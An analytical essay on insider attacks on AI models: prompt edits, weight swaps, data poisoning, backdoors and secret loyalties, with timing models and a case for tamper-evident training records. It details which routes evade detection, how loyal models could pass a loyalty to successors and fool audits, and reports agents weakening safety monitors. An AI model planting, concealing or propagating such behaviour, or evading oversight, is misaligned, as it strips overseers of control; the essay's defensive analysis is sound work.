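# How the durability of a covert change to an AI model affects insider incentives and security priorities

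## Where a model can be altered and how long each change lasts

A covert alteration of an AI model is a deliberate, undisclosed and unauthorised change to how the model behaves. Insiders can make one most easily. An insider is anyone with legitimate access to a developer's systems, from a junior engineer to the chief executive, including a person recruited by a foreign state. Insiders can rewrite the model's standing instructions, replace the file that holds the model, or plant examples in its training data. An edit to the instructions may last only until the next edit, while a planted example may affect models the company has not yet designed. How long a change lasts affects whether an insider would find it worth the risk, and therefore which part of the system a security team should protect first.

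### From training data to a working product

A language model consists of weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, and the software that runs them. Most commercial developers publish little about how they produce the weights. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, publishes nearly everything about its Olmo models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports how much data each training stage used and how many days it took.

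In pre-training, the first stage, the model learns to predict text from a general collection of web pages, academic papers and computer code. The larger Olmo 3 model, which has 32 billion weights, trained on 5.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in this stage. Two shorter runs of 100 billion tokens each followed, one on higher-quality material such as mathematics and code problems, the other on a mix with many long documents. The three runs together took about 47 days on up to 1,024 processors. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but behaves little like an assistant.

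The model learns that conduct in post-training. The Olmo team showed the model worked examples, then pairs of better and worse answers. Finally the team used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a reward signal strengthens whatever led to success. This took about nine days. One base can become several products. The Olmo 3 base became a Think model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, an Instruct model, which answers directly, and a set of research models. After release, the team ran the reinforcement learning for another 21 days and issued the result as Olmo 3.1 Think. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, describes the same sequence of pre-training and post-training for Claude Sonnet 5.5, and says the training data included synthetic material that other models generated.

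Developers save the weights as files during training. To deploy a model, staff approve one of these files and load it onto the servers that answer users. The developer can also start each conversation with a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, Claude's web, desktop and mobile apps use one, and the company updates it periodically. The updates do not apply to the API, the service through which other firms build Claude into their own products. A prompt can noticeably change behaviour without changing the weights. On Anthropic's test of political even-handedness, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 86.2% through the API with no added instructions and 95.7% on claude.ai, where the system prompt applies.

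### Integrity, backdoors and secret loyalties

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) applies to AI the distinction security engineers make between confidentiality and integrity. Confidentiality means that weights, training data and user conversations stay secret. Integrity means that the model, its data and the infrastructure for training and serving it are free from secret or unauthorised modification. Copying the weights breaches confidentiality without changing the model. An insider who plants a behaviour breaches integrity and can do so without any file leaving the company, so safeguards that detect large outgoing transfers are of little use. Banerjee and Aarne consider integrity the more neglected of the two. They know of no framework against tampering equivalent to the one that the research organisation RAND has given developers against the theft of weights.

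A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular signal, the trigger, is present. For example, a coding assistant might write insecure software whenever its input contains a certain phrase, and otherwise work normally. Whoever plants the backdoor sets the trigger and the behaviour in advance.

A secret loyalty can be much broader. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, says a model has one when its outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, the principal, and nobody has disclosed this to operators, auditors or users. The principal might be a state, a company or one executive. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* adds that someone must have caused the tendency on purpose. In 2025, xAI's Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's views before answering some political questions. xAI called this behavior unintended,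 and if that is correct, the added condition would exclude it.

Backdoors and secret loyalties overlap. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* sorts loyalties by how many situations activate them and by how freely the model chooses its actions. A loyalty with one trigger and one fixed action is in practice a backdoor with a beneficiary. At the opposite extreme, the model judges for itself, in every interaction, whether and how it could help the principal. According to *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, the threat from a backdoor is limited to what one model can do while it is in service. But a loyalty meant to help its principal once AI systems hold substantial power almost always has to pass into later models, because today's model will probably have been retired by then.

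### Four routes compared

An insider can intervene at four points in this process. The training times below are for Olmo 3, and larger commercial models may take longer.

| | System prompt edit | Model swap | Post-training data | Pre-training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Write access to the live prompt | Write access to the stored or served weights, or influence over which model the company deploys | Access to mostly private datasets, reward signals or graders | None for public web text; write access for the company's filtered collection |
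| Time to take effect | The next conversation | As soon as the servers load the new weights | Up to about 9 days of training, then release checks | Up to about 56 days of training, then release checks |
| Precision of aim | High in wording, limited by how well the model follows it | High: the insider settles the behaviour beforehand | Medium to high | Low |
| Who could see it | Staff who read the prompt; users, where the company publishes it | Staff who compare served weights with approved ones; users barely | Data and training staff; auditors of the finished model | Data staff; anyone who tests the base or a model built on it |
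| What ends it | The next edit that removes it | The next release, or a return to the approved weights | Retraining from a clean saved version; perhaps further post-training | A new base model without the data; perhaps any later training |
| How far it can reach | Every conversation in products that use that prompt | Every user of the replaced model | Models that learn from the dataset, or from those models' outputs | Every model built on that base, and later bases that reuse the data |

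An insider could add a plain sentence to the prompt in favour of some person, but for the change to last, everyone who reads the prompt would have to miss it and everyone who edits the prompt would have to leave it in. If the company used separate prompts for separate products, the insider would need to add such a sentence to several of them. *Secretly Loyal AIs* gives this kind of tampering a low plausibility rating but rates a disguised instruction much higher. People outside the company see less of the prompt text. For its current models, Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt, which applies in some chats with web search turned off, but not the versions used in other chats.

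Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough research note, says that swapping a secretly loyal model into production could be much easier than a sophisticated attack on training data, and that leading developers probably do not yet prevent such swaps reliably. *Secretly Loyal AIs* suggests that each way of replacing a company's main internal model would be difficult and would likely be discovered. Both assessments could be right, since a swap may be hard but still easier than any other available method. Neither assessment is based on measurements from inside a company.

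A developer can detect a swap by computing a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the weights on its servers and comparing it with the fingerprint of the approved file. Banerjee and Aarne recommend doing this regularly, but warn that the method carries over poorly to training, where the weights change constantly and no fixed reference exists. Customers are less able to detect a swap because they usually receive only text, sometimes with a little technical metadata, according to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025). In *API-TAIL*, TokenRhythm Technologies (2026) tried to detect substitution from the text alone. It simulated 16 settings in which a provider used a different model for a tenth of its answers. With 200 requests, the test caught the substitution 99% of the time in the median setting and never in the worst one. The test also requires a copy of the genuine weights, which customers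 of a closed model do not have.

Pre-training data is easier to reach than post-training data, but it gives an attacker less control over the result. Much of it comes from the public internet, so outsiders can poison it too. But Banerjee and Aarne point out that the attacker cannot control whether the planted text gets through the filters, whether the developer selects it, or whether it has the intended effect. Post-training data is mostly private, so an attacker generally needs to be inside the company, and can then learn how the filters work. Banerjee and Aarne also suspect that companies vet this data less strictly. Poisoning a model can take little data. They cite an experiment in which 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of up to 13 billion weights. A broad loyalty would probably take more. *Secretly Loyal AIs* expresses doubt that pre-training could instil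 one at all, because a model at that stage is too weak to take on a complicated goal.

Text in the pre-training data can affect every product built on that base model, but all the company's later work gives the effect a chance to fade and staff a chance to find it. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* gives a loyalty the best odds of lasting if it is added last, when no later training can erode it. The essay adds that this is difficult in practice because frontier models are "never really done training".

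### What "durable" can mean

A change can last in three senses. It *survives* if the altered behaviour remains after further training of the same model. It is *inherited* if the behaviour appears in a successor, meaning a later model built with the data, weights, outputs or labour of the earlier one. It stays *concealed* until defenders discover it. People who call an attack durable may mean any of these, and a change can last in one sense without the others.

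If someone secretly swaps a model's weights for an altered version, the alteration can disappear within weeks, even if nobody notices it, when the company releases an update trained from the approved weights. A political slant, by contrast, can last even after it is discovered. Banerjee and Aarne think evaluators can easily find a consistent slant by asking a model many political questions. Removing it is harder because nobody can readily trace it to particular examples among trillions of training tokens, and further training may suppress the obvious signs while subtler ones persist.

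A backdoor in a base model might survive all of the post-training and still last only as long as the products built on that model, if the company trains its next base model on fresh data.

The four routes are hardest to rank when a change is removed from one model but inherited by the next. Suppose an insider's edit to a system prompt lasts one week, during which the model writes training examples, grades answers or filters data for its successor. Restoring the prompt does not remove that week's work from the training collection. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists synthetic pre-training data, reinforcement-learning environments and AI-based evaluators among the means by which a rogue person or model could manipulate later generations. Companies increasingly rely on these tools. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports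 that AI agents at leading developers now generate and filter pre-training data and supply the reward signal in post-training. It also reports that automated monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, of which people read about 50. Experiments are needed to establish whether a planted behaviour would pass to a successor this way. If it can, the shortest-lived edit in the table could have effects as lasting as those of poisoned pre-training data.

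### What the insider stands to lose

An insider must choose between speed and reach. A change to the prompt or the deployed weights takes effect at once, but the company can undo it almost as quickly. The insider can also withdraw it early, which shortens the time in which it could be discovered. A change to training data may reach more models, including future ones, but it takes weeks or months to show any effect and may not have the intended one. Its success also depends on colleagues' decisions in the meantime about filtering, further training and release. It is unclear which kind of change an insider would think worth the risk, and therefore whether defenders should start by protecting the deployed model or the data.

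The insider's risk depends on whether somebody notices the change, whether the discovery leads to a name, and what the company or a prosecutor does next, so visibility alone is a poor guide to it. If forty engineers share an account that can edit the system prompt, all of them may see a strange new sentence without anyone being able to establish who wrote it. A poisoned dataset might go unnoticed for two years, but if the company requires a signed approval for every dataset, the signature will still show who approved it. Undoing the change doesn't protect the insider either, since a company can restore a prompt in minutes and keep the log entry that shows who edited it.

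## A simple model of the insider's choice

Governments face a similar choice when they hold a secret way into another country's computers. Using it may reveal it, and the other side will then fix the weakness, but the other side may also fix it while the government waits. Axelrod and Iliev, in *Timing of cyber conflict* (2014), built a short mathematical model of when to use the secret means of entry, which they call a resource and say may include an insider. A covert alteration of an AI model fits this description fairly well, as long as the insider can decide when it takes effect.

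### Waiting for high stakes

Time in the model passes in periods, for example years. In each period the holder of the resource knows the current stakes, s, meaning how much there is to gain by using it now. The holder does not know what the stakes will be later, only how likely each level is. Two probabilities describe the resource:

- Stealth, S, is the chance that it will still work next period if the holder uses it now.
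- Persistence, P, is the chance that it will still work next period if the holder leaves it alone.

Persistence is closer to durability than stealth is. An edit to a system prompt that colleagues rewrite every few weeks would have a low P, while a backdoor in a base model that the company will build on for two years might have a high one. Axelrod and Iliev cite evidence that other people independently rediscovered only about 3–5% of the flaws found in the Chrome and Firefox browsers over three years, which implies a P close to 1 for ordinary software flaws. As a guide to stealth, they note that attacks using zero-days (flaws the software's maker does not yet know about) lasted 312 days on average.

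The holder uses the resource whenever the stakes, s, are at or above a threshold, T. Pr(s ≥ T) is the chance that this happens in a given period, and G(T) is the average gain when it does. The discount factor, w, makes later gains count for less. At w = 0.9, a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today. V is the total value of holding the resource, including all future periods.

If the stakes reach the threshold, the holder gains G(T) and still has a working resource next period with probability S. That future prospect is worth wSV today. If the stakes fall short, the holder gains nothing now but has a working resource next period with probability P, which is worth wPV. Weighting the two outcomes by their chances gives

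V = Pr(s ≥ T) × [G(T) + wSV] + [1 − Pr(s ≥ T)] × wPV

V appears on both sides because a resource that survives is worth as much next period as it is now. Moving every term with V to the left and dividing gives

V = Pr(s ≥ T)G(T) / [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T)w(P − S)]

The best threshold is the one with the highest V. It can also be found by comparing the two options. Acting now is worth s + wSV and waiting is worth wPV, so the holder should act whenever s is at least w(P − S)V, the future value the holder gives up by exposing the resource.

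Suppose the stakes are set by rolling a fair six-sided die, w is 0.9, and using the resource halves its chance of survival. A short-lived resource might have P = 0.2 and S = 0.1. A holder who acts at any stakes gains 3.5 on average, so V = 3.5 / (0.82 + 0.09) = 3.85. Waiting for a 2 or more lowers V to 3.72, and waiting for a 6 lowers it to 1.20. Acting now reduces the expected value of future use by only 0.35, which is less than the smallest possible gain of 1.

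For a durable resource with P = 0.9 and S = 0.45, acting at any stakes gives V = 3.5 / (0.19 + 0.405) = 5.88. A holder who waits for stakes of 3 or more acts two-thirds of the time and gains 4.5 on average when acting, so V = 3 / (0.19 + 0.27) = 6.52. No other threshold gives a higher value. Under this policy, acting reduces expected future value by 2.64, which is more than the holder would gain by acting at stakes of 1 or 2.

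In international affairs, the biggest events matter far more than ordinary ones. Axelrod and Iliev represent this by changing the payoffs on the die to 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. They give no values for this version, but their equation can be used to calculate them.

| Payoffs | Resource | Best policy | Value under best policy | Value if used at any stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | Short-lived (P = 0.2, S = 0.1) | Act at any stakes | 3.85 | 3.85 |
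| 1 to 6 | Durable (P = 0.9, S = 0.45) | Wait for 3 or more | 6.52 | 5.88 |
| 1 to 32 | Short-lived (P = 0.2, S = 0.1) | Wait for 2 or more | 11.55 | 11.54 |
| 1 to 32 | Durable (P = 0.9, S = 0.45) | Wait for 16 or more | 24.62 | 17.65 |

The holder of the short-lived resource still acts almost immediately, while the holder of the durable one waits for a 16 or a 32, even though this means a 17% chance of losing the resource before using it.

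Stealth has the opposite effect on timing. With P held at 0.8, raising S from 0.1 to 0.7 lowers the best threshold on the ordinary die from 3 to 1. If S equals P, acting adds no risk, so the holder should act at every opportunity.

Axelrod and Iliev conclude that defenders should not judge their vulnerability by what they see when stakes are low or moderate, because an attacker may be waiting. In the table's last row, a durable alteration that is still in place does nothing in two periods out of three, so it has a 30% chance of doing nothing for three periods in a row. A company could therefore learn a good deal about short-lived alterations from three quiet years, but much less about durable ones.

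The model also predicts that when defenders search harder, a covert resource becomes less persistent and its holder has reason to use it sooner. Axelrod and Iliev expected the growing trade in zero-days to have this effect, since more people would be looking for the same flaws. Better auditing of AI models should have a similar effect. A planted change would be worth less, and an insider who still wanted one would have reason to use it early, when it could probably do less harm. But an insider's access is also a resource with its own persistence. If a company announces in January that strict new controls will start in June, an insider who had been content to wait has a reason to act before then.

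### Stuxnet

Axelrod and Iliev apply the model to Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. By their account, it temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the plant's 5,000 centrifuges and delayed the programme by perhaps six months. They infer that Stuxnet had low persistence, because it relied on four zero-days and anyone might have found and fixed one of them, and good stealth, because it escaped detection for 17 months. The stakes were high, since a delay was most valuable before Iran could build a weapon. The model implies that an attacker should use such a resource as soon as possible, and Axelrod and Iliev conclude that Stuxnet's attackers apparently did.

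Forensic studies of the worm complicate this account. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues at the security company Symantec, analyses an early version that was in circulation by November 2007. That version exploited no flaws in Microsoft's software, so the argument from four zero-days applies only to later versions. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, suggests another reason for low persistence. The early version closed valves to raise the gas pressure inside the centrifuges, and this attack depended on the exact layout of the plant. Iran later changed the number of centrifuges in each group, which would have made the attack useless. Updates to an AI model could disable a planted behaviour in the same way.

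Langner also shows that stealth was partly the attackers' choice. The early version could have wrecked hundreds of centrifuges per infected controller, but it monitored the equipment closely and stopped short of that, probably because Iranian engineers would have traced a mass failure to its cause. Axelrod and Iliev treat S as given, whereas these attackers accepted less damage to stay hidden. An insider could do the same by planting a slight bias instead of a blatant one.

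In 2009 the attackers became less careful. The new version changed the speed of the centrifuges, spread by itself and used several zero-days. This made it much easier to recognise as malicious, and an antivirus company found it in 2010. It still contained the inactive code of the earlier attack, which Langner thinks might otherwise never have been discovered. An insider who has made two alterations could lose both in the same way if the discovery of one leads the company to search for others. *CyGym* (2025), a framework that simulates cyber conflict as a game between two sides, includes part of this effect. Once the attacker uses a zero-day, the defender knows about it and can change strategy, whereas the defender in Axelrod and Iliev's model never reacts.

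Stuxnet is a weak test because Axelrod and Iliev never assign values to P, S or the stakes for it. A post on a University of Kent blog made this objection a week after the paper appeared, calling the concepts very useful but pointing out that the case studies don't use the formula.

Real actors also sometimes act early when waiting would be the better choice under the model. In 2010 China halted exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for electronics, while Japan was holding the captain of a Chinese trawler. China supplied 97% of the world's exports and could probably have kept that leverage for years. Japan released the captain within three days, but importing countries then invested in other sources. Axelrod and Iliev think China should have waited for a more important dispute. An insider could be just as impatient, so defenders cannot assume that everyone with a durable alteration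 will save it for a crisis.

### Losses after discovery

Paulson and Griffin, in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, think the original model is a good start but impractical. They find the stakes too vaguely defined to measure, especially in polarised politics, where people regard every situation as high-stakes. They also object that the stakes in one period are unconnected to those in the next, so nobody can use a threshold to decide when to act. Finally, the equation has no explicit term for losses, such as the diplomatic damage after Germany discovered the bugging of Angela Merkel's phone. Axelrod and Iliev say the estimate of gains should account for such losses, but they don't explain how.

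Paulson and Griffin leave the stakes out of their model and use a gain that can change over time and a loss in every period after discovery. They show that if gains and losses stay constant or shrink steadily, the holder should act either immediately or never, because delay only reduces a positive expected total and cannot make a negative one positive.

For Stuxnet they chose P = 0.2, S = 0.8, w = 0.9, an initial gain of 5 and a loss of 2, and found that immediate use was best. If the loss is 3 instead, their equation implies that the attack should never be used. Persistence does not affect this decision. The numbers are guesses, but in this version of the model a moderate increase in the loss from discovery can stop an attack that a large reduction in persistence would not.

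The advice is less clear when gains vary randomly. Using Stuxnet immediately was still always best when gains swung by 1 unit per period, but it was best in only about 35% of simulated runs when they swung by 5 units. Each run picked the best moment with hindsight, which no attacker has, so the simulation probably exaggerates the case for waiting. The equation also mistakenly applies persistence only to the gain in the first period of use, so in the model a weapon that stopped working before its launch could still produce gains afterwards. If this is corrected, the now-or-never rule still holds when gains and losses are constant, but the simulated percentages could change.

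### Adding personal punishment

A government that loses a cyber weapon can build another, but an insider who is caught may lose their career or go to prison. Neither paper models this personal penalty. The calculation below is an original illustration with invented numbers.

Let a generation be the time from one major model release to the next. An alteration gives the insider a benefit, b, in each generation it is active. It stays undiscovered through that generation with probability q. If it is not discovered, it survives into the next generation with probability r. Discovery ends the alteration and brings the insider a single penalty, F.

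The alteration is active in the first generation, has a chance rq of being active in the second, (rq)² in the third, and so on. These add up to 1/(1 − rq), the expected number of active generations. Each of them brings the benefit b and a chance 1 − q of the penalty. Without discounting, therefore:

Expected benefit = b / (1 − rq)

Expected penalty = F(1 − q) / (1 − rq)

The expected benefit and the expected penalty have the same denominator, and durability, r, appears only there. A longer-lasting alteration therefore increases both in the same proportion. The insider comes out ahead only if b is greater than F(1 − q), however long the alteration lasts.

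Suppose q is 0.9, b is 1 and F is 8. An alteration that lasts a single generation (r = 0) has an expected benefit of 1 and an expected penalty of 0.8. One with r = 0.9 has an expected benefit of 5.26 and an expected penalty of 4.21. Both are worthwhile on average, but neither is if F rises to 12. However, the chance of eventually being caught is 10% for the short-lived alteration and 53% for the durable one. An insider who dreads prison too much to go by averages alone may therefore prefer the short-lived one.

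The tie breaks once planting the change is itself risky. Suppose that F is 8 and each attempt carries a 5% chance that the insider is caught before gaining anything. The short-lived change is now worth −0.21 on average, and the durable one 0.60. An insider who wanted five generations of influence through short-lived changes would have to take that 5% risk five times. *Secretly Loyal AIs* raises this problem for loyalties that an attacker must reinstall in each new model.

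Durability also matters more when the stakes are rising. If the benefit grows by 10% each generation, the expected benefit of the durable alteration increases from 5.26 to 9.17. That exceeds its expected penalty even when F is 12, at which point the short-lived alteration is not worth planting. The insider could also wait to plant a change until there is more to gain, but only if their access lasts that long.

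Discounting doesn't affect the tie if the insider discounts benefits and penalties at the same rate and they arrive together, but it matters when the benefit comes late. Suppose a secret loyalty is useless until the fifth generation. If r and q are both 0.9, it has a 43% chance of still being active by then. Discounting at 0.9 per generation reduces the value of the benefit by about another third, so a benefit of 1 in the fifth generation is worth only 0.28 at the start. Because the risk of punishment begins immediately, an impatient insider would prefer a change that brings benefits quickly.

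The calculation has so far assumed that the insider can no longer be caught once an undiscovered alteration disappears, but lasting records could still identify them. Suppose logs give investigators a 50% chance of doing so after the alteration has gone. The chance of being caught rises from 10% to 55% for the short-lived alteration, and from 53% to 76% for the durable one. With F at 8, neither is now worthwhile for the insider, but the short-lived one loses far more of its appeal. This assumes that the company keeps equally good records of both. If it logs every prompt edit but not what goes into the training data, an insider has a reason to alter the data instead.

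### Where the comparison with AI fails

Waiting is more dangerous for an insider with a dormant backdoor than for a government with an unused exploit. The government can keep the exploit on its own computers, but the backdoor sits inside the company's model, where auditors may find it, and the insider could be punished even if nobody ever triggered it. An insider whose access is secure might therefore do better to delay planting the backdoor. *Secretly Loyal AIs* expects attackers to delay in this way until models can pass a loyalty on.

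The stakes in AI are also likely to rise over time rather than vary like rolls of a die, because control over models' behaviour should become more valuable as they become more capable and companies give them more responsibility. Suppose the insider can use a change only once and the stakes grow at a steady rate. Waiting one more period is worthwhile if the growth factor multiplied by wP is greater than 1. If w and P are both 0.9, growth of 24% per period is enough. If P is 0.2 instead, the stakes would have to rise more than fivefold each period. Steady growth could therefore lead the insider to leave a durable change dormant for a long time, while giving almost no reason to delay using a short-lived one.

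The distinction between stealth and persistence applies to a backdoor with a password, which is unused until someone supplies the password, but not to a loyalty that is always active. If the model acts on even small chances to help its principal, the loyalty is in use from the first day and there is no single moment of attack. Persistence then has no meaning, and the outcome depends on whether the company notices the continuing activity.

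The sabotage software fast16 resembles this case more than Stuxnet does. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Uncover Pre-Stuxnet fast16* (2026), it dates from 2005 and tampered with the results of high-precision calculation software. The researchers who analysed it believe the attackers wanted to produce the same errors across a whole facility, in which case checking a result on a second computer there might not have helped. Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*, quotes a report that the possible consequences ranged from faulty research to catastrophic damage to equipment. Nobody publicly documented fast16 until 2026, but that does not show how long it kept working.

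A broad loyalty may still involve waiting, but the AI model would choose when to act. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* expects a loyal model to behave well for a long time and act only when it has enough leverage to secure its principal's position. Stuxnet waited in a much simpler way, for conditions its makers had fixed in advance. Before each attack, the early version checked that the plant had been running steadily, which McDonald and colleagues say could take about 30 days. An insider who plants a broad loyalty cannot be sure what conditions the model will wait for, and may be unable to change them later. With a password, people choose the timing, but somebody must be able to deliver it after the model is in service, so an insider who has left the company would need another way to reach the model.

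Finally, Axelrod and Iliev assume the same persistence in every period, but the risks to an AI alteration vary over time. Unless a backdoor is likely to pass into the next base model, its persistence falls almost to zero just before the company switches to that model, and an insider then gives up almost nothing by using it. An insider who knows the release schedule might therefore act at stakes that would not have justified the risk a month earlier. Companies that relax their monitoring of a model shortly before retiring it would be doing so just when an insider has more reason to act.

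## The case for protecting the training record first

A covert alteration usually ends when the company retires the altered model. But a model that helps build its own replacement could pass the alteration on, so an insider's single act could affect every system the company makes afterwards. The case for protecting training data first rests on this exception. An edit to a live prompt or a swap of deployed weights would matter as much only if it were also passed on to later models.

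### From one loyal model to every later one

Tom Davidson describes in Forethought's note on data poisoning how a secret loyalty could pass from one AI model to the next. An attacker plants the loyalty in a model that the company uses for its own research. AI systems then take over almost all of that research, so copies of the loyal model write the code, prepare the data and run the training for the next model. They tamper with this work so that the next model has the same loyalty. That model is more capable, and it does the same to its own successor. Eventually all of the company's AI systems are far more capable than people, serve the same person or group, and help them seize power.

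*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that the original loyalty is the hardest to create, because the company's other models are still honest and might notice the attempt and oppose it. Once loyal models do the development work, they help with every later attempt, and any remaining human oversight is the only check. Later systems could be copies of the loyal model, further-trained versions of it, or separate models designed by loyal AI researchers. Deleting the original weights and everything built from them would not be enough, because a separately designed model could still carry the loyalty.

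The process can also start with a backdoor that falls short of a loyalty. Davidson considers one whose password removes a model's safety restrictions. An insider could exploit it to plant a loyalty in the next model. He worries less about this version but thinks it may be much harder to defend against.

The previous section assumed that q, the chance of escaping discovery in each generation, was fixed. Inheritance changes the insider's calculation because loyal models could raise q if the company relied on them to audit their successors. If q rises from 0.9 to 0.99, an insider who faces a penalty of 8 needs a benefit of only 0.08 per generation to break even, compared with 0.8 before. If the loyalty always passes to the next model, its expected life rises from 10 generations to 100. The numbers are invented, but they show why a durable alteration is a greater threat when a company lets its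 models check one another.

### Why an insider might wait

In 2025 Banerjee illustrated the timing with three imagined models. Agent A, released in 2030, cannot reliably instil a loyalty in another model. Agent B, from 2031, can barely do so, and Agent C, from 2032, can do it easily. The insider has access to a version of each without safety restrictions.

An insider who plants a loyalty in Agent A loses it when Agent B replaces Agent A, and must then start again and risk being caught again. An insider who waits a year can have Agent B plant the loyalty in itself and later in Agent C, and the later step needs no further human action that investigators could trace. But because Agent B is only just capable of this, it would probably need a lot of computing power and time to find a working method, and colleagues might notice. Banerjee therefore expects an insider to wait until a model resembles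 Agent C.

Suppose an insider has a 10% chance of being caught in the act each time they plant a loyalty in a model. If they plant it in five successive models, they have a 41% chance of being caught at least once. If later models inherit the loyalty from the first, the insider takes the 10% risk only once, although somebody may still discover the loyalty afterwards.

The example predicts that insiders will make few serious attempts to plant a loyalty until AI does most of the work of AI research, because before then too many people might see the tampering and report it. But an insider might try sooner to find out whether the method works, or because they expect to lose access. The prediction also does not cover simple backdoors, which can be useful to an attacker without being passed on to another model.

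### How much AI research is already automated

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company now has an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Until June, AI agents in its research organisation had put in less total working time than people. By mid-August, they were putting in 3.1 workdays for every human workday.

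A second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), followed in November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures. In October, agents working without human intervention completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so more capable models may explain only part of the increase.

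Agents succeeded 79% of the time when they monitored training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when they wrote code for running finished models. Monitoring is one way a company might notice tampering, so a loyal model could be in a position to hide an alteration in its successor well before it could build that successor alone.

OpenAI says that "humans are still central to AI development" (quoted in Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). Its researchers still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. In the months before the September report, more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention.

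Two incidents at OpenAI show how much access its agents already have. In July the company discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. In October it disclosed that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. A secretly loyal model with the same access could have done similar things for its principal, though neither incident is evidence of a secret loyalty.

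METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three months inside Anthropic measuring how much AI was speeding up research there. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. In *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, the blogger invertedpassion (2026) adds that Anthropic did not let METR publish many of the data points and had an interest in showing rapid progress ahead of its stock market listing.

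METR's tests of public models do not depend on what companies say about themselves. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities these models need for AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

Forecasts differ on how soon AI could do the work of AI researchers. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and possibly within months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI cannot yet design and develop its own successor, and that this is not inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

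Today's systems are probably still closer to Agent A than to Agent C, since people choose what to train and often have to step in. But if OpenAI meets its target, it will have an automated researcher in about 15 months, well before the dates in Banerjee's example. A company that wants complete records before then has little time to build them.

### What the company would record

A provenance record is a tamper-evident log of what went into a model, where it came from and who approved it. Banerjee and Aarne describe most of the parts. The company would keep its datasets on storage that prevents overwriting, hold copies in separate places, and regularly recompute each file's hash to check for changes. It could protect the log by including the previous entry's hash in each new entry. Anyone who changed an old entry would then have to change every later one too, and a colleague with an earlier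 copy could spot the difference.

The log would also record every filter, edit and merge between the raw material and the final training set. If poisoned examples turned up later, investigators could work out at which step they entered. For web text, the company would save the URL and the time of collection.

For synthetic text, the training record would include the name of the model that produced each example. Banerjee and Aarne consider this critical because a model can acquire a trait from another model's outputs even when the text seems unrelated to that trait, especially if the two models share a base model. They advise particular care with text that a model under development has generated for its own training. Davidson would accept data generated midway through a training run only after staff had traced and vetted its source.

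More than one person would have to approve any change to a dataset or to the software that filters it, so an insider would need to deceive or recruit a colleague. This rule would protect the company less well against its own leaders. Banerjee and Aarne point out that senior executives can often override security controls, and Davidson and colleagues think an executive at a leading AI project is the most likely principal of a secret loyalty. They recommend security that can also withstand senior executives.

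Suppose that in November auditors find a hidden loyalty in a model that wrote training examples all spring. If the company had kept a complete training record, staff could list those examples, identify every model trained on them and restore weights saved before any of them were used. Otherwise, staff would have to suspect every model the company had trained since the spring.

Banerjee and Aarne imagine a similar problem with software. In their scenario, which begins in late 2028, a developer takes nine months to discover that its popular coding agent has been inserting vulnerabilities. By then the agent has written nearly all new code, and nobody can tell which parts are safe. Companies and governments have to rewrite years of infrastructure.

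A record works only if it is complete. Training software would have to reject any file that isn't in the record, or an insider could add unrecorded data.

### Why recording has to start early

A company can improve its filters or hire more auditors after a scare, but it cannot recreate logs it never kept. A hash computed today can reveal later changes to a file, but not whether somebody altered it last year. Web pages change or disappear, and employees who remember how they assembled a dataset leave the company. Repeating the training may not settle the question either, because two runs on the same data can produce different weights. Banerjee and Aarne warn that auditors who cannot reproduce a run may struggle to rule out tampering.

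Even if most insiders wait for Agent C, the company may train Agent C partly on text collected or generated years earlier. A log that began with Agent C would show that this text came from the company's archive, but not how it got there.

Engineers may have little time to build a training record once AI research is automated. Davidson and colleagues cite his own estimate of a 40% chance that, in the first four months after full automation, better software alone would bring three years' worth of progress at the pace of the early 2020s. In that case, several generations of models could inherit a loyalty before engineers had finished designing the record.

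Davidson is less insistent on starting immediately than this suggests. He writes that if research shows defenders can succeed only by recording all training data, companies may need to start building the infrastructure well before the danger arrives. But he ranks this behind two other reasons to study the problem now: developing better defensive techniques and forecasting when attacks will become feasible. He also thinks companies will probably have full tracking by the time a catastrophic attack is possible, because very capable AI could speed up the engineering.

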